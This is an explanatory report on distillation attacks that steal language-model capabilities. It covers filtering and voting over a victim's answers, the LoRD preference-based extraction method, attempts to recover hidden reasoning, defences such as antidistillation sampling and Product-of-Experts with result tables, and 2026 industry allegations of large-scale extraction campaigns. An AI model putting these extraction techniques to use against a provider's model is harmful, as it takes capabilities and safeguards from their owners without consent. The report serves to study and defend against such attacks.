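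OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company trained copies of the same pretrained model on a stronger model's work. The training data contained either the stronger model's exact reasoning or only what users normally see, which is the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the interactions with tools. Training on the exact reasoning generally gave better results on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. However, OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training, the model that had learned from exact reasoning was ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other model did better with less computation.

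That further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and gets a reward for good answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that this training can make up for poorer labels. Data that is easy to get from current APIs improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did when reinforcement learning followed. A substitute can apparently work out some of the missing steps through practice, at least on tasks where it can check its answers.

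### Choosing among answers

An attacker can choose which of a language model's answers to train on, or how much weight to give each, instead of refining them, because two essays can't be averaged the way two probability vectors can. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) benchmarks such methods, including keeping only answers that match the known solution, keeping only questions that the substitute gets wrong, and having another language model judge each answer's quality. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) combines the first and third by discarding solutions with wrong final answers, then any remaining ones in which a judge model finds faulty steps.

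Filtering changes which inputs are in the transfer set, so it isn't label refining in the strict sense. It also discards answers that used part of the query budget. If the victim is right 70% of the time, 10,000 queries leave 7,000 usable answers, and filtering helps only if training on those produces a better substitute than training on all 10,000. The attacker also needs to know the correct answers. These are easy to get for many problems in mathematics and programming, where the attacker mainly wants the solution steps, but not for an essay.

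A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited the steps in medical reasoning from a base model and a distilled version of it. On 784 questions that both answered correctly, 22.1% of the base model's steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the distilled model's, excluding steps the audit left undecided. An attacker who kept every solution with a correct answer would therefore have kept many faulty steps. The study didn't include training a new model on the filtered solutions, so it doesn't show how much harm those steps do.

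If the attacker doesn't know the correct answer, they can ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. The answers are random draws, so voting can correct random errors, but it reinforces systematic ones, as self-distillation does. Suppose the victim gives the right number 60% of the time and the same wrong number the rest of the time. The majority of five answers is then right 68% of the time, for five times as many queries. But if the victim is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the label worse.

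Attackers can also train the substitute on preferences. Instead of copying one text, the substitute learns to make the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. The victim can provide the labels by grading answers the substitute writes, instead of writing the answers itself as usual.

### Extraction that imitates alignment training

Developers use preferences to train commercial chatbots, in a stage called alignment. Liang, Ye and colleagues argue that an attack should resemble this stage, and their method, LoRD, does so without collecting preferences from the victim. The substitute generates two answers to each question, and LoRD checks which one became more probable as the victim's answer guided the substitute's training.

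Suppose that the probability of answer A rises from 0.010 to 0.014, while that of answer B falls from 0.020 to 0.019. B is still more likely, but A has moved in the victim's direction, so A becomes the positive example $y^+$ and B the negative one $y^-$. If neither answer is good enough by a fixed threshold, the victim's own answer takes the place of $y^+$. Leaving out a final rescaling, training then increases

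$$(1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{g_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{g_\theta(y^- \mid x)} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{g_\theta(y_{\text{vic}} \mid x)}{g_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_{\text{vic}}$ is the victim's answer and the clip limits how much the second term can contribute. Liang, Ye and colleagues gave both terms equal weight. Without the second term, the substitute would soon be rewarding itself for its own answers, the same danger that comes with any pseudo-label.

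Liang, Ye and colleagues compared LoRD with ordinary training on the victim's text, using the same number of queries for both and averaging the results over five runs. PIQA accuracy is the share of correct answers. The translation scores are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference translation and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Queries | Before stealing | Victim's text | LoRD | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
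| PIQA | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English | 16 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement on every task. On PIQA it added 13.8 points. LoRD added another 2.5, about two and a half standard errors, so that extra gain is probably real. LoRD's gains on Czech and German were tiny, and on summarisation the two methods did not differ statistically. LoRD sometimes did worse than ordinary training when the substitute had fewer than a billion parameters, presumably because such a small model rarely writes an answer worth learning from.

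They also report that LoRD needs about 87% fewer queries on PIQA. This figure compares the points at which each method stops improving, not the queries needed for the same accuracy, so it is a poor measure of how many queries LoRD saves. Their theory predicts that both methods reach the same result with enough data. If so, LoRD's advantage should matter mainly when the attacker can make few queries.

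Imitating the victim's safety training gave mixed results. On one set of conversations, a substitute trained with LoRD had an automated toxicity score of 3.55, compared with 4.87 after ordinary training. But its profanity score was 2.84 rather than 1.66, close to the untrained substitute's score. A substitute trained with LoRD also tends to inherit less of a watermark hidden in the victim's choice of words, because it learns partly from its own sentences.

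### Making answers less useful for training

The simplest defence is to withhold the most informative labels. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, note that the threat of distillation gives providers a reason to hide token probabilities and summarise reasoning traces. OpenAI also tries to stop attackers from extracting the hidden reasoning. In its automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its initial safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained substitutes on the reasoning summaries of commercial models and found that the substitutes still picked up some of the victims' ability.

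Antidistillation sampling changes the text itself. While the victim writes, the defence lowers the probability of tokens that would teach a thief's model the most, judging by a smaller stand-in model. In the notation of Allouah and colleagues, if $v(x,y)$ is the training value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal version of the defended model gives it the probability

$$\tilde f(y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

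A larger $\lambda$ gives more protection but moves the text further from what the victim would have produced. In the garden example, if "cat" had a value of 1 and the other tokens 0, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13.

Computing these values is slow, so Allouah and colleagues proposed a faster defence, Product-of-Experts. It multiplies the victim's and the stand-in's probabilities, each raised to a power, and so favours text that is likely under both models. If the stand-in gave the three animals probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, weighting the two models equally would give 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26.

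They then tested both defences against a thief who refines the data. The substitutes in each comparison trained on the same victim's answers to the same prompts, with the same training procedure, and differed only in how they weighted the answers. One substitute counted every answer equally, and the other gave each answer a weight proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ measures how well training on that answer aligns with improving at the task. Answers that ended up repeating one word got little weight. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

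| Problems and defence | Victim | Substitute, equal weights | Substitute, chosen weights | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

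This comparison is one of the few that hold the queries fixed, and its result matches the results for classifiers. Choosing weights did not improve the stolen model's accuracy when the answers were clean, but improved it by 18 points when antidistillation sampling had spoiled some of them. Similarly, self-distillation helped *Black-Box Dissector* most under the strongest defence. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the victim's accuracy by about 5 points, a naive thief's by 23, and the adaptive thief's by only 5.

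The published procedure chooses the weights by measuring progress on the task with data that the naive thief didn't use, such as a held-out validation set, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. Simple filtering also improved on equal weights, though by much less than the chosen weights did. The smaller gain on MATH under Product-of-Experts could be due to chance, because the results with equal weights varied a lot between runs.

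Altered text can also be worse for honest users in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made the reasoning switch to another language when the question was in English, even if the final answer was right. An alternative is to rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. The method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) does this and is designed to keep the information a reader needs. Allouah and colleagues found that a different rewriting defence, by Ma and colleagues, can noticeably reduce the quality of the reasoning.

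How well these defences perform depends on what researchers assume the attacker can do. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed that a larger query budget recovered most of the performance lost to antidistillation sampling at its milder settings. They recommend basing the budget on what an attacker could afford, not on the size of a benchmark. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that some defences look effective right after distillation but fail once the attacker trains the stolen model further.

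*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that controls the random draws behind a model's answers without changing the probabilities. In its simplest form, the tenth answer to every account uses the same random numbers, so accounts whose tenth question is the same get the same text. Someone with a single account sees ordinary, independent answers. A thief with 50 accounts and 200 queries on each gets 10,000 answers but only 200 different ones, and the theoretical limit on the substitute's error on new data becomes about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times looser. The full version links the draws only for questions with similar meanings, so it does less against a thief who asks about many different things. The defence removes information that repeated sampling would otherwise give, and it made the substitutes worse in tests on images, mathematics and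 code.

### What companies alleged in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) noted disagreement over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

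In a memo to US lawmakers earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI also described attempts to recreate the whole training pipeline. Such a pipeline would normally include cleaning the collected answers and training on preferences, which are the counterparts of label refining.

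In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three already mentioned. The agencies also stressed that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions over six weeks.

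Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July and attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* noted that the company gave no success rate.

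Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reported, and it didn't respond to a request for comment from CyberScoop. Outside researchers found that Kimi K3 sometimes produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of American models. They cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

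These allegations include the number of requests and accounts, but none compares a model trained on the answers as received with one trained on filtered or graded answers, so they don't show how much refining added. The published experiments don't show this either, because a gain of 2.5 points with 64 queries is very weak evidence about an operation with millions.
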